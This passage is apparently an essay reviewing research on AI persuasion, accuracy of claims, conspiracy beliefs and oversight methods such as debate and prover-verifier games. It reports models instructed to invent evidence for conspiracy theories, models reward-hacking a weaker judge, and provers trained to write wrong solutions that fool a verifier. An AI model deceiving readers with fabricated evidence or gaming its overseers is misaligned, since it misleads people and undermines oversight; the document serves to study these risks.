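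$$\text{persuasion} = a + b\,(\text{all claims}) + c\,(\text{inaccurate claims}).$$

An extra accurate claim raises only the first count, so it goes with a change of $b$ points. An extra inaccurate claim raises both, so it goes with a change of $b + c$. If false claims were especially persuasive, $c$ would be positive. The published coefficients give these results:

| Conversations | Extra accurate claim ($b$) | Extra inaccurate claim ($b + c$) | 95% interval for $c$ |
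|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, 13 models | +1.21 | −2.24 | −4.05 to −2.86 |
| First experiment, GPT-4o only | +0.43 | +0.23 | −4.07 to +3.66 |
| Second experiment | +0.49 | +0.14 | −0.89 to +0.18 |
| Third experiment | +0.31 | +0.01 | −0.51 to −0.08 |

None of the rows suggests that false claims persuade better than true ones. In the third experiment, which used only commercial models, accurate claims seem to have produced nearly all of the persuasion. The first row exaggerates the difference because the 13 models included some very small ones that made many errors and also argued poorly. All four rows compare averages for whole groups of conversations, and the researchers didn't assign true and false claims at random, so other differences between the groups may have affected the results.

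The falsehoods most likely came along with the facts. But whatever changed their mind, someone who has just been persuaded still has reason to worry. Nearly a third of the claims in the most persuasive conversations contained errors, compared with one in six in the average conversation.

### Champion debaters against a fast typist

In June 2026 several of the same researchers published *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether skilled people could match these models. In the study, 56 competitive debaters tried to change strangers' opinions in text chats. All had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time each, and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. The strangers weren't told whether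 their partner was human.

The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, 4.6 points less than the AI systems did. The AI systems' replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters', and appeared in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write each reply.

Forty-three debaters then came back for eight hours of coaching. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how much each of their conversations had changed the other person's mind, and read what the AI would have written at any point. Their effect rose to 9.7 points, though the rise was small enough to be due to chance, and the AI was still 4.1 points ahead.

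The researchers also made the AI write about as briefly as the debaters had and wait about 92 seconds before each reply. Under these limits, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with a difference of 0.0 points (95% interval from −1.7 to +1.6).

The restrictions cut the AI's claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasive effect. This was measured on a logarithmic scale, where going from 3 claims to 6 counts as much as going from 20 to 40. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the AI's advantage came from the volume of information it could deliver.

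That is probably most of the explanation, but it doesn't quite fit the slowed-down AI's tie with the coached debaters. Coaching added about 1.6 claims to the debaters' conversations, an increase of 54%, so they must have gone from about 3 claims to between 4 and 5. The slowed-down AI made more than twice as many and persuaded people no better, so the coached debaters were more persuasive per claim. They may have chosen better arguments, or people may have valued something else about them.

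Slowing the AI also changed more than the number of claims it made. People's ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points out of 100, but their ratings of how much they enjoyed the conversation and how understood they felt also fell, by 6 or 7 points. An experiment that varied only the number of claims, with length and speed fixed, would separate these effects.

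People were very poor at noticing when a persuader's claims were wrong. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had a correlation of only 0.05 with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were linked as closely as accurate ones to people's feeling that they had learned a lot. In this study, unlike the third experiment of 2025, accurate and inaccurate claims were also about equally linked to persuasion. The two results disagree about whether accurate claims are more persuasive, but neither suggests that inaccurate claims are.

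### Paid to read to the end

All these experiments paid people to take part. Many of the 2025 participants were willing to continue past the required two turns, and the average was seven, but they had already set the time aside. In the debater study, the typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. AISI points out that nobody knows how many people would choose to have a long, fact-filled political argument with a chatbot, and a campaign would benefit little from a chatbot that can make 22 claims if people close it after one message.

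The contest with the debaters also took place in text, where a fast writer has the greatest advantage. People in a room together can interrupt, and a speaker can't say 294 words in a second. The persuaders were strangers to the people they chatted with, so the contest didn't test the friends, doctors and colleagues whom people usually trust.

The models were also instructed to persuade, so the 30% error rate shouldn't be read as the rate in everyday answers, such as when someone asks a chatbot to explain both sides of a tax proposal.

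Much of the effect also wears off. In a September 2026 follow-up, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The AI's small remaining effect suggests that people hadn't merely given the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

The models could affect behaviour as well as opinions. In another experiment in the 2026 study, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Conversations with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for conversations with professional fundraisers. About four and a half months later, the researchers offered people a new £1 and could no longer detect an effect from either kind of conversation.

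### When a long list of facts is evidence

Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible reasons why messages with more claims persuade more, but their data can't distinguish between them. Each claim may add a little to the persuasive effect. A longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular reader. Or readers may take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing each one. They also mention that long, rapid messages may give people less opportunity to think of objections.

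Judging an argument by how many facts it lists makes some sense when a person wrote it, because facts take time to find and a speaker who makes specific claims risks being caught if they are wrong. After a day's research, the debaters averaged about three checkable claims per conversation. A person would normally need to know the subject well to produce 20. A language model can write 20 in a second whether or not they are true, so the cue loses most of its value, much as quotations did when a model learned to attach them to guesses.

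Even a list of true facts may be no evidence for a conclusion if the writer chose them to support it. Suppose 100 equally important facts bear on whether a policy is good, and that 60 of them favour it if it is good and 40 favour it if it isn't, with the rest counting against it. A writer could then list 40 true facts in the policy's favour whether or not it is good.

A researcher who doesn't care about the outcome draws 20 of the facts at random, and 15 favour the policy. Writing $\binom{n}{k}$ for the number of ways to choose $k$ things from $n$, the result is

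$$\frac{\binom{60}{15}\binom{40}{5}}{\binom{40}{15}\binom{60}{5}} \approx 159$$

times as likely if the policy is good as if it is bad. That is strong evidence.

Now an advocate, whose job is to argue for the policy, lists 15 facts in its favour. There are at least 40 such facts to choose from whether the policy is good or bad, so the advocate could have listed 15 for a bad policy too. The reader has learned 15 facts but has no more reason than before to think the policy is good.

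The models in these experiments were advocates of this kind. In Chen and colleagues' second experiment, each model argued against the participant's existing view. GPT-5 increased support for the two policies by 20.9 percentage points among people who had opposed them, and increased opposition by 11.9 points among people who had supported them. The direction people moved depended on which side the researchers had assigned to the model, so it was not evidence of which side was right.

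A reader can avoid this problem by asking for the facts on both sides or finding out how the writer chose them. In the example, the length of the list also becomes informative if the advocate has to keep adding facts. A bad policy has only 40 facts in its favour, so a list of 50 true facts would prove that the policy is good. But if the advocate invents facts when the real ones run out, a bad policy also gets a list of 50, and a reader who can't identify the ten invented facts can't distinguish that list from one for a good policy.

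## Whether true claims have an advantage

Unlike political questions such as net zero, conspiracy theories can show whether it is easier to persuade people of something true, since most of the popular ones are false.

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), people described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory, responding to each person's evidence with specific facts. Belief fell by about 20% on average, the effect lasted at least two months, and even people with deeply entrenched beliefs changed their minds. The study's corrected data, released in September 2026, reduced the number of people in the main analyses from 2,190 to 2,044, but these results still held.

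Costello, Pennycook and Rand suspected that earlier corrections had failed to shift belief in conspiracy theories because they were too weak and too general. An influential view had been that evidence can't shift these beliefs because they satisfy psychological needs. A professional fact-checker who assessed claims made by the model rated 99.2% of them true, 0.8% misleading and none false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*. Bonnefon and Bago, in *Generative AI as a tool for truth*, welcomed the result as a counterweight to fears about AI and misinformation.

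A truth advantage, meaning that arguments for true claims persuade people more than arguments for false ones, could arise in at least three ways: more good evidence may exist for true claims, models may argue better for them, or readers may notice when an argument is false. Rand leans towards the first explanation. In an interview that To Vima republished, he said that most conspiracy theories "just don't make sense", which makes them especially vulnerable to facts. But the 2024 experiment couldn't show that the truth had an advantage, because the model never argued for a conspiracy theory.

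### The same conversation in both directions

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, filled that gap with four experiments on 3,996 Americans. Each person named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Only those who answered between 25 and 75 could continue. A model then argued either for or against the theory. In three of the experiments, it was allowed to invent evidence. A fact-checking model judged 91% of the theories false and 2% true, so arguing against a theory nearly always meant arguing for the truth.

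| Model | Instruction | Change in belief when it argued against the theory | Change when it argued for the theory | Share of its claims for the theory that were false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | May invent evidence | −12.1 points | +13.6 points | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o | May invent evidence | −12.9 | +11.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o | Must be accurate | −11.0 | +4.6 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | May invent evidence | −17.1 | +23.2 | 40.7% |
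| Gemini 3 Pro | May invent evidence | −25.3 | +16.1 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | May invent evidence | −18.5 | +20.9 | 82.1% |

When GPT-4o could invent evidence, it raised belief in the conspiracy theory about as much as it lowered it. It argued for the theory in 97% of conversations, with or without its ordinary safeguards. Claude, Gemini and Grok differed in whether they were better at raising or lowering belief, but on average they moved it about 20 points either way.

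A lack of real evidence doesn't much limit a model that can make evidence up, and these models nearly always argued as instructed. So these comparisons mainly test whether readers notice falsehood. If they did, the effect was on average too small to detect.

In the two GPT-4o experiments without an accuracy rule, people rated the model's arguments as stronger when it argued for the conspiracy theory than when it argued against it (4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84, in the first experiment). They also said it had told them more that was new (6.15 out of 10, compared with 5.14) and rated it as more collaborative, though no less biased. Trust in AI rose in both groups of the first experiment, but more among people whom the model had misled. One likely reason is that these people already half-believed the theory, so the model was agreeing with them. The ratings are weaker evidence than the changes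 in belief, because in a pooled analysis of all four experiments, limited to conversations in which the model argued as instructed, people rated the model more highly when it argued against the theory.

Large changes in belief were more common when the model argued for the truth, which the averages don't show. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved by 40 points or more when the model argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it, and the pattern was the same with the newer models. Arguing for a theory tended to convince people that there might be some truth in it, while arguing against it led a smaller number to drop it almost completely. The scale may explain part of this difference, because people started at 55 on average, so more of them had room to fall by 40 points than to rise by 40.

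The false beliefs were also easy to reverse. People who had heard the case for a theory then read a notice that the AI might have lied to them, and talked to a fresh copy of GPT-4o that rebutted the false claims one by one. In the first experiment, their belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before either conversation. One participant began 49% confident that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour, was 99% confident after hearing the case for it, and ended at 10%.

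In the fourth experiment, people who had heard the case against a theory received the same kind of correction, and their belief in the theory stayed lower. So beliefs based on true claims held up better under checking than beliefs based on false ones. The test wasn't neutral, however, since the checker had instructions to look for falsehoods and the first group had just learned that the AI had probably deceived them. The correction also came within minutes, and when a chatbot misleads someone at home, they don't normally get one.

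### An instruction to be accurate

In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to always use accurate and truthful arguments. The instruction hardly changed how much GPT-4o lowered people's belief, but it reduced how much GPT-4o raised belief by about 60%, from 11.9 points to 4.6.

Some of that fall came from the model changing sides. In 14.8% of the conversations in which it was supposed to support the theory, it didn't, often because it had begun to list accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief in those conversations fell by 14.4 points. For the overall average to be +4.6, the remaining conversations must have raised belief by about

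$$\frac{4.55 + 0.148 \times 14.4}{0.852} \approx 7.8 \text{ points}.$$

Costello and colleagues attribute the weaker effect largely to the model switching sides. But the drop from 11.9 to 7.8, which is more than half of the total fall, occurred in conversations where the model followed its instructions and just had a weaker case.

This is the most direct evidence that true claims have better supporting material. The accuracy rule stopped both sides from using invented evidence, but only the side arguing for conspiracy theories became much less persuasive. Even among conversations where the model argued as instructed, its effect was about 3 points smaller when it argued for the theories than when it argued against them, though this exploratory result only just reached significance.

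A gain of 7.8 points from accurate claims is still substantial. In the first two experiments the model was free to lie, but even in the most accurate quarter of conversations, arguing for a theory raised belief by about 11 points. The model could emphasise suggestive facts, leave out their context or place two true claims side by side so that they implied something false. This is called paltering, and it became more common when researchers trained a shopping assistant on customers' ratings. *Falsehoods Offer No Persuasive Advantage over Selective Facts* (Allen, Tohidi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment in which false text was no more persuasive than factual text that was selectively framed. An accuracy rule therefore restrains a persuader much less when there are plenty of favourable facts to select from than when there are few.

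GPT-5.2 behaved as if it had such a rule without being given one. When Costello and colleagues told it to promote a conspiracy theory and allowed it to invent evidence, it tried to promote the theory in only 21.4% of conversations. It argued against the theory in 62.5% and refused outright in most of the rest. Only 3.6% of its claims were false, and belief in the theories fell by 14 points. If all models behaved this way, true claims would have a very large advantage, but because the models usually wouldn't argue for false ones, not because of any skill in readers.

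### What people would post

Before and after the conversation, people in the fourth experiment also wrote a mock social media post about their theory and said how likely they would be to share it. Among those who heard the case against the theory, the proportion who would post in its favour fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the proportion who would post against it rose by 22.2 points.

Arguing for the theory had much less effect on what people would post than arguing against it. Claude and Grok raised the share who would post in its favour by 8.8 and 8.5 points, increases barely within what chance could produce, and Gemini had no clear effect. Yet these models had changed people's private beliefs about equally in both directions. Even among people whose beliefs hadn't moved in the direction the model argued, arguing against a theory changed what they would post more than arguing for it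 did.

Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they say in public because sharing something false can damage their reputation. But supporting a conspiracy theory can be embarrassing even if it is true. An experiment with unpopular truths and respectable falsehoods would show whether people were avoiding falsehood or embarrassment. Nobody published these posts, so they only show what people said they would do.

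### Advisers with a track record

A reader who can't spot a false argument may still be able to learn which advisers to trust. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 30 two-choice reasoning questions, such as whether a billiard ball or a scale model of the Earth of the same size is smoother.

People first answered all 30 questions and then discussed five of them with an adviser. The adviser built a track record in the first four conversations by arguing for the right answer in all, half or none of them. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the person. Some people saw the correct answer after each conversation and others never did. The table shows how often people switched to the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation.

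| Experiment and number of people | Feedback | Fifth question | Adviser had always been right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 people) | Yes | One the person was unsure about | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (128) | No | One the person was unsure about | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 (106 of 420) | Yes | The right answer the person was surest of | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 (97 of 420) | No | The right answer the person was surest of | 38% | – | 48% |

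The other 217 people in the third experiment got a one-line hint instead of a conversation.

People learned to rely less on a bad adviser when they got feedback. Without feedback, they relied as much on an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row as on one that had been right all four times. The 10-point difference in the last row could be due to chance.

In the third experiment, the adviser's final answer was always wrong, so the 67% had been very sure of a correct answer before a reliable adviser talked them out of it. Feedback had protected other people from a bad adviser, but it left these people vulnerable when a good adviser started making mistakes. Feedback also didn't help enough in the first experiment. After four errors in a row, 61% of people still took the bad adviser's word, while about 40% would have switched by chance because they were so unsure. They rated its reliability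 at only 2.5 out of 7.

Jones and colleagues found that people's trust in the adviser was high from the first conversation, and that feedback about errors lowered their trust. The researchers had expected people to start out wary and come to trust an adviser that kept being right.

People without feedback resisted some of the false answers. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, they switched to the adviser's answer 81% of the time when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. But they didn't distrust the adviser after rejecting a wrong answer. They may have felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

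The choice of questions made that conclusion unusually hard to reach. For each person, Jones and colleagues picked two questions the person had confidently got right and two they had confidently got wrong, so people could not use their confidence to judge the adviser's accuracy. In ordinary life, someone who knows a subject well can use that knowledge to test a chatbot.

There is some evidence that people do this. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet argue for right and wrong answers in a ten-question quiz. When people stayed at least 80% confident in a right answer that Claude had argued against, they followed its advice less often afterwards (60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6%). The same experience with a human persuader had no effect. Jones and colleagues' results are therefore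 most relevant to subjects where people's confidence is a poor guide to whether they are right, and where they are also likely to want advice.

### When the truth did help

In their first two experiments, Jones and colleagues found no advantage for true claims on the fifth question. In the first experiment, advisers persuaded 76% of people when arguing for the right answer and 82% when arguing for the wrong one, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

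They then pooled 677 conversations from all four experiments in which the model disagreed with the person and its track record couldn't have affected the comparison. It persuaded people 81% of the time when it was right and 71% when it was wrong. Nearly all the difference came from people who were sure of their answer.

| How sure the person was at first | Estimated truth advantage |
|---|---|
| 50% | About 1 point |
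| 90% | About 17 points |

More confident people were harder to talk out of their answers, mainly when they were right. As confidence rose from 50% to 90%, the model's estimated success rate at talking people out of a right answer fell from 82% to 60%, but for a wrong answer it fell only from 83% to 77%. Someone who is confidently right often has a reason that holds up when a model attacks it. This is good evidence that readers can notice falsehood when they know something relevant. But confidence is not a reliable sign of being right, because 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

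The advantage also depended on having an argument to examine. People who got a hint saw only a line that supposedly stated the correct answer, without reasons. In the first four rounds, those who got no feedback switched to 25% of the right answers and 32% of the wrong ones. So something in the conversation helped people recognize the wrong answers, since the right ones weren't simply more plausible in themselves.

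GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 conceded in 8% of the conversations in which they had to defend a wrong answer, but in only one of the 1,467 in which they defended a right one. In the hardest case, the question was on which day a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day is half as big as it is on day 10. The answer is day 9, and models that had to argue for day 5 conceded more than half the time. When Jones and colleagues removed the 12 concessions among the 677 pooled conversations, the overall advantage of true claims fell just short of significance, although the link with confidence remained. So some of the advantage may come from models arguing less well for false claims.

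This is hard to study further with models alone, because the right answer is usually the one a model would have given anyway. If developers trained a model to believe something false, it might argue best for that. In the fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues gave some people a human adviser, whose own opinion could differ from the one they had to defend. Of the 386 participants, 123 acted as advisers and 263 made the decisions, all with feedback.

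GPT-5 persuaded people in 83% of all conversations, and the human advisers did in 65%. On the final question, GPT-5 succeeded 55% of the time when it had been right half the time before, and 90% when it had a perfect track record. A perfect record hardly helped the human advisers (51%, up from 45%), perhaps because their explanations were bad. Even when they were defending the right answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, such as that "the helium in the balloon makes it defy gravity", compared with about 5% for GPT-5.

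Being right helped the human advisers more clearly than it helped GPT-5. On the final question, the humans persuaded 65% of people when they were right and 33% when they were wrong. GPT-5 persuaded 78% and 63%, a difference that could be due to chance. The humans did worst when defending a wrong answer they had initially rejected, succeeding 26% of the time, compared with 43% for a wrong answer they had chosen themselves. People seem to be bad at arguing for what they think is false, which protects their listeners, and models appear to have less of this handicap.

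People who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability answered more questions correctly but weren't clearly harder to persuade. People who enjoy thinking hard were somewhat harder to persuade.

### Why other studies found a larger advantage

In Liu and colleagues' quiz, people chose Claude's answer 88.6% of the time when it was right and 45.7% when it was wrong. This gap overstates the advantage of true claims, because people who took the quiz alone already got 70.2% of the questions right, so many of those who agreed with a right answer hadn't needed persuading.

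A truthful Claude raised people's accuracy by 12.2 percentage points compared with working alone, and a deceptive one lowered it by 15.1. The false arguments had a slightly larger effect in points, but they also had more answers to change. People working alone got only about 30% of answers wrong. The truthful arguments corrected the equivalent of 41% of those wrong answers, while the deceptive arguments spoiled about 22% of the right ones. As a share of the answers that could be changed, the truth had nearly twice the effect, as one would expect if people who know an answer are harder to persuade. The size of this advantage is uncertain because the figures for agreement and accuracy don't quite match, since people who agreed with right answers 88.6% of the time should have been right equally often. The design also can't show whether better evidence, better arguing or readers' own knowledge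 produced the advantage.

*Understanding the impact of persuasion techniques in climate change mis- and disinformation* has a similar limitation. Readers agreed much less with false statements about the climate than with true ones, and found them less persuasive. But many people already have views about the climate, so some readers may have disagreed with the false statements before reading them.

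The most direct disagreement comes from *Truth over falsehood* (Fay, Ransom and colleagues, 2025). In four experiments with 4,607 people, messages that their writers meant to be true persuaded readers more than messages meant to be false, and readers were more willing to share them. According to *New research suggests truth has a natural competitive edge over misinformation* (Setionago, 2026), some writers had to base their case on information they believed to be true, others on information they believed to be false, and a third group could write what they liked. GPT-3.5 wrote the messages in two of the experiments. The messages meant to be false often made readers believe the claim less than before.

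Fay and colleagues found that arguments made of false material persuade less well. Their writers had to use falsehoods, so they lost the best true points and may have had nothing plausible to put in their place. The study also used short messages and GPT-3.5, a much weaker model than the later ones. In Costello and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o could mix a few well-chosen inventions into a case made mostly of accurate claims. Fay and colleagues' result is therefore compatible with Costello and colleagues' finding that a skilled persuader can do as well for a false conclusion as for a true one when it is free to choose its material.

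Gneezy and Serra-Garcia (2025), in *Why Don't People Lie More?*, came closest to isolating people's ability to notice falsehood. Each of 100 students recorded two 30-second videos, one describing a real news story and one describing a story they had made up. For either video, they earned $10 if a viewer believed it. Viewers had little to go on except the speaker's words and manner, and they believed 56% of the true videos and 52% of the false ones, a $d'$ of only 0.1. When people judged a model's answers to exam problems and could read its reasoning, their $d'$ was 0.6.

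The students had expected viewers to believe 67% of the true videos and 51% of the false ones, and this mistake seems to have discouraged lying. In another experiment, Gneezy and Serra-Garcia offered speakers twice as much money for a false video as for a true one. When speakers were paid only if a viewer believed them, 33% lied, compared with 81% when they were paid regardless. Training a model on viewers' actual reactions would create a much weaker incentive for truthful output, because the reward would reflect the 4-point gap between 56% and 52% instead of the 16-point gap the students expected.

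## Debate and checkable solutions

Lying is riskier for someone who is rewarded for being believed when somebody else knows the facts and is rewarded for exposing the lie. *AI safety via debate* (Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, 2018) proposes a training method based on this idea. Two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers, a less capable judge picks the winner, and training rewards winning.

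The proposal works only if "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", as Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) write in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. The judge only has to recognise a flaw in an argument when the other side points it out, as people do in the card puzzle. The exam experiment that showed readers both sides was a weaker test, because one model wrote both arguments and received no reward for winning with either.

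### A story the judge cannot read

Michael and colleagues used human debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team. The questions came from the same collection of long stories that Wen and colleagues used. Two debaters read the story. One argued for the right answer and the other for the most tempting wrong one. The judge never saw the story, but the debaters could quote short passages from it. The software highlighted text that matched the story exactly, so debaters could not pass off an invented quotation as real, though they could still make up an interpretation.

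The judge decided when to stop, and received the score

$$\log_2 p - 0.05\,t,$$

where $p$ is the probability the judge gave to the right answer and $t$ is the number of times they asked for another round. Giving each answer 50% and stopping at once scores −1.

Other judges questioned a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. These judges were right in 74% of 96 sessions, compared with 84% of 154 debates (p = 0.04). Debates were also shorter (2.7 rounds, compared with 4.0) and revealed only 3.5% of the story on average. Judges of debates averaged a score of −0.89. Judges with a single adviser averaged −1.24, which is worse than they would have scored by stopping before the adviser said anything.

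When a single adviser misled a judge, the usual problem was missing evidence. In 52% of these errors, the judge had failed to get the key passage from a dishonest adviser. In 46% of the wrong verdicts after debates, the honest debater had overlooked useful evidence, and in 25% the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other.

Michael and colleagues also tested GPT-4 as a debater and as a single adviser. Judges were about equally accurate after hearing a debate (78%) or a single adviser (80%), partly because GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers. Assuming that single advisers defended right and wrong answers equally often, their results can be converted into the rates at which judges accepted each kind of answer.

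| Single adviser | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 74% | 13% | 1.8 |
| Skilled people | About 88% | 40% | 1.4 |

Skilled advisers were more persuasive whether or not they were right, and judges became no better at telling right advisers from wrong ones. Judges' accuracy rose by 6 points when people replaced GPT-4 as debaters, and fell by 6 points when people replaced it as single advisers. Each change is small enough to be due to chance, but a larger experiment soon found the same pattern.

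### More persuasive debaters

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used language models as the debaters and advisers, again with stories the judges couldn't read. A program marked each quotation as verified or unverified. To make a model more persuasive, the researchers used best-of-$k$ selection, in which the model wrote up to 32 versions of each argument and another model picked the most persuasive. The results below are for GPT-4 Turbo with 16 versions.

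| Judges | No help | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The single adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time, but it still helped people, presumably because its verified quotations were real evidence. Debate helped much more. People who can read the whole story get about 89% of such questions right, and somewhat more of the clearer ones that Khan and colleagues selected.

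As the debaters became more persuasive, the model judges became more accurate. As single advisers became more persuasive, the judges became less accurate. Khan and colleagues measured persuasiveness with Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players, and gave each model one rating for arguing for right answers, $E_C$, and another for wrong ones, $E_I$. When copies of the same model debate each other, these ratings imply that

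$$P(\text{judge is right}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(E_C - E_I)/400}}.$$

The judge's accuracy depends only on the difference between the ratings for right and wrong answers. The judge is right 64% of the time when the difference is 100 points and 76% of the time when it is 200. Making a model 300 points more persuasive on both sides would not change the judge's accuracy. In the experiment, debaters' ratings rose more for right answers, so the difference grew, but single advisers' ratings rose more for wrong answers, so it shrank. Khan and colleagues suggest that earlier training had already made the models good at defending right answers and bad at defending wrong ones, leaving more room to improve on the wrong ones.

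Much of the judges' accuracy came from the quotations. Model judges were less accurate when debaters could argue but not quote, and they were more accurate with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together. Prose of any kind seems to have helped the side that was wrong. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified evidence, a debater could make up a different story in which the wrong answer is right. The reward model that had no access to the stories could be misled in this way, and there was no opponent to object.

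### When the judge has the same facts

Debaters can reveal parts of a story that the judge hasn't read. In many real cases, though, the judge can see everything relevant but can't reason about it as well as the debaters can. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested both situations with language models as judges on nine tasks, including reading, mathematics, logic and questions about images.

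Judges were more accurate with debate than with the single adviser on every type of task. Kenton and colleagues also had the judges answer with no help. When the text was hidden from the judges, all but the weakest did better with debate than with no help, though judges did best when they could read the text themselves. When nothing was hidden, debate made little difference. GPT-3.5 did better with it, Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no clear change, and Gemini Pro 1.5, which was judging copies of itself, did worse. Judges were again more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, but the effect was smaller than in Khan and colleagues' study.

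Kenton and colleagues point out that debate can easily outperform an adviser who is wrong half the time. In cases where the adviser defended the answer it would have chosen itself, it was right 84–88% of the time on the text tasks. Judges mostly agreed with it, including when it was wrong. In debates, judges caught many more of its wrong choices but rejected slightly more of its right ones. On the hidden-text tasks, the adviser alone led to more correct verdicts than debate did.

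Judges can be about as accurate with a single adviser as with a debate and still accept more wrong answers. Suppose the human advisers in Michael and colleagues' study had been right 90% of the time, and judges had still accepted 88% of their right answers and 40% of their wrong ones. The judges would have been correct 0.9 × 88% + 0.1 × 60% = 85% of the time, about the same as in the debates. But they would have accepted 40% of the wrong answers, compared with about 16% in debates, assuming debate worked equally well whichever side was right. Debate is most useful to someone who needs to catch the errors of a model that is usually right.

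The newest human study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), used no hidden text. It covered ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Claude Opus 4.5 made the arguments, and about half the judges started with a false general belief about the subject. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it (p = 0.028). With a single adviser, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

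This result is encouraging but weaker than the paper's title suggests. The percentages are consistent with groups of 92 and 80 people. With 92 people, 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing, and the 9-point gap between the two groups' final scores has a margin of error of about 15 points. The debate group also started lower, so it had more room to improve. Carro and colleagues write that the benefit carried over to related questions, but the rise, from 50.6% to 58.4%, could easily be due to chance.

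Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall may be due to chance. When several copies of one model discussed a question, a minority with the right answer abandoned it more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected itself. Groups of different models showed the opposite pattern. Carro and colleagues also cite a 2026 finding by Elasky and colleagues that, when no information is hidden, debate helps only if the debaters are better than the judge at classifying answers as right or wrong.

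Judges may also respond to an argument's style. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) used one set of instructions to fix the evidence and conclusion of each turn and another to control only the style. It concluded that cognitive biases compromise debate. Models may also be more persuasive when they argue for what they believe. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reported this for subjective questions, which have no right answer to check. If the same holds for factual questions, debate would favour the model's beliefs whether or not they are true.

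All these experiments used finished models, whereas the original proposal was about training. Arnesen, Rein and Michael found that training models to win debates helped judges, although training a model to argue unopposed didn't. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes a test on mathematics in which researchers trained a model using the verdicts of a weaker model as the training signal, and used the known answers only to measure progress. Without an opponent, the model quickly learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, and its performance got worse. When a critic argued against the model's solutions, the judge stayed reliable, and the model reached a higher accuracy and maintained it through many more training steps. But the researchers had to constrain the players, because otherwise the critic was liable to learn to fool the judge.

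### Solutions that a weaker model can check

A developer can also train a model to write explanations that are easy to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried this at OpenAI with school mathematics problems.

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), OpenAI researchers first trained a model from the GPT-4 family only to get the right answers. It became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer as it solved each problem in several ways, and they eventually became largely unintelligible. The researchers then gave people 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. People made nearly twice as many errors on the heavily trained model's solutions as on those from less heavily trained versions.

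The alternative training repeats a cycle:

1. A small model, the verifier, learns to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, using problems with known answers. Its pretraining took about a thousandth as much computation as the large model's.
2. The large model, the prover, trains to write correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing. A wrong solution that the verifier finds convincing counts against it.
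3. The prover also practises the opposite role, writing wrong solutions that the verifier accepts. These go into the next verifier's training examples.

A trick that fools one verifier therefore tends to fail against the next. Ideally, the prover always gives correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and the verifier rejects every wrong solution from any prover of the same kind. The verifier would then have a hit rate of 100% and a false-alarm rate of zero. Rejecting every wrong solution is a much stricter requirement than a low false-alarm rate on ordinary mistakes, because it includes mistakes written to fool the verifier.

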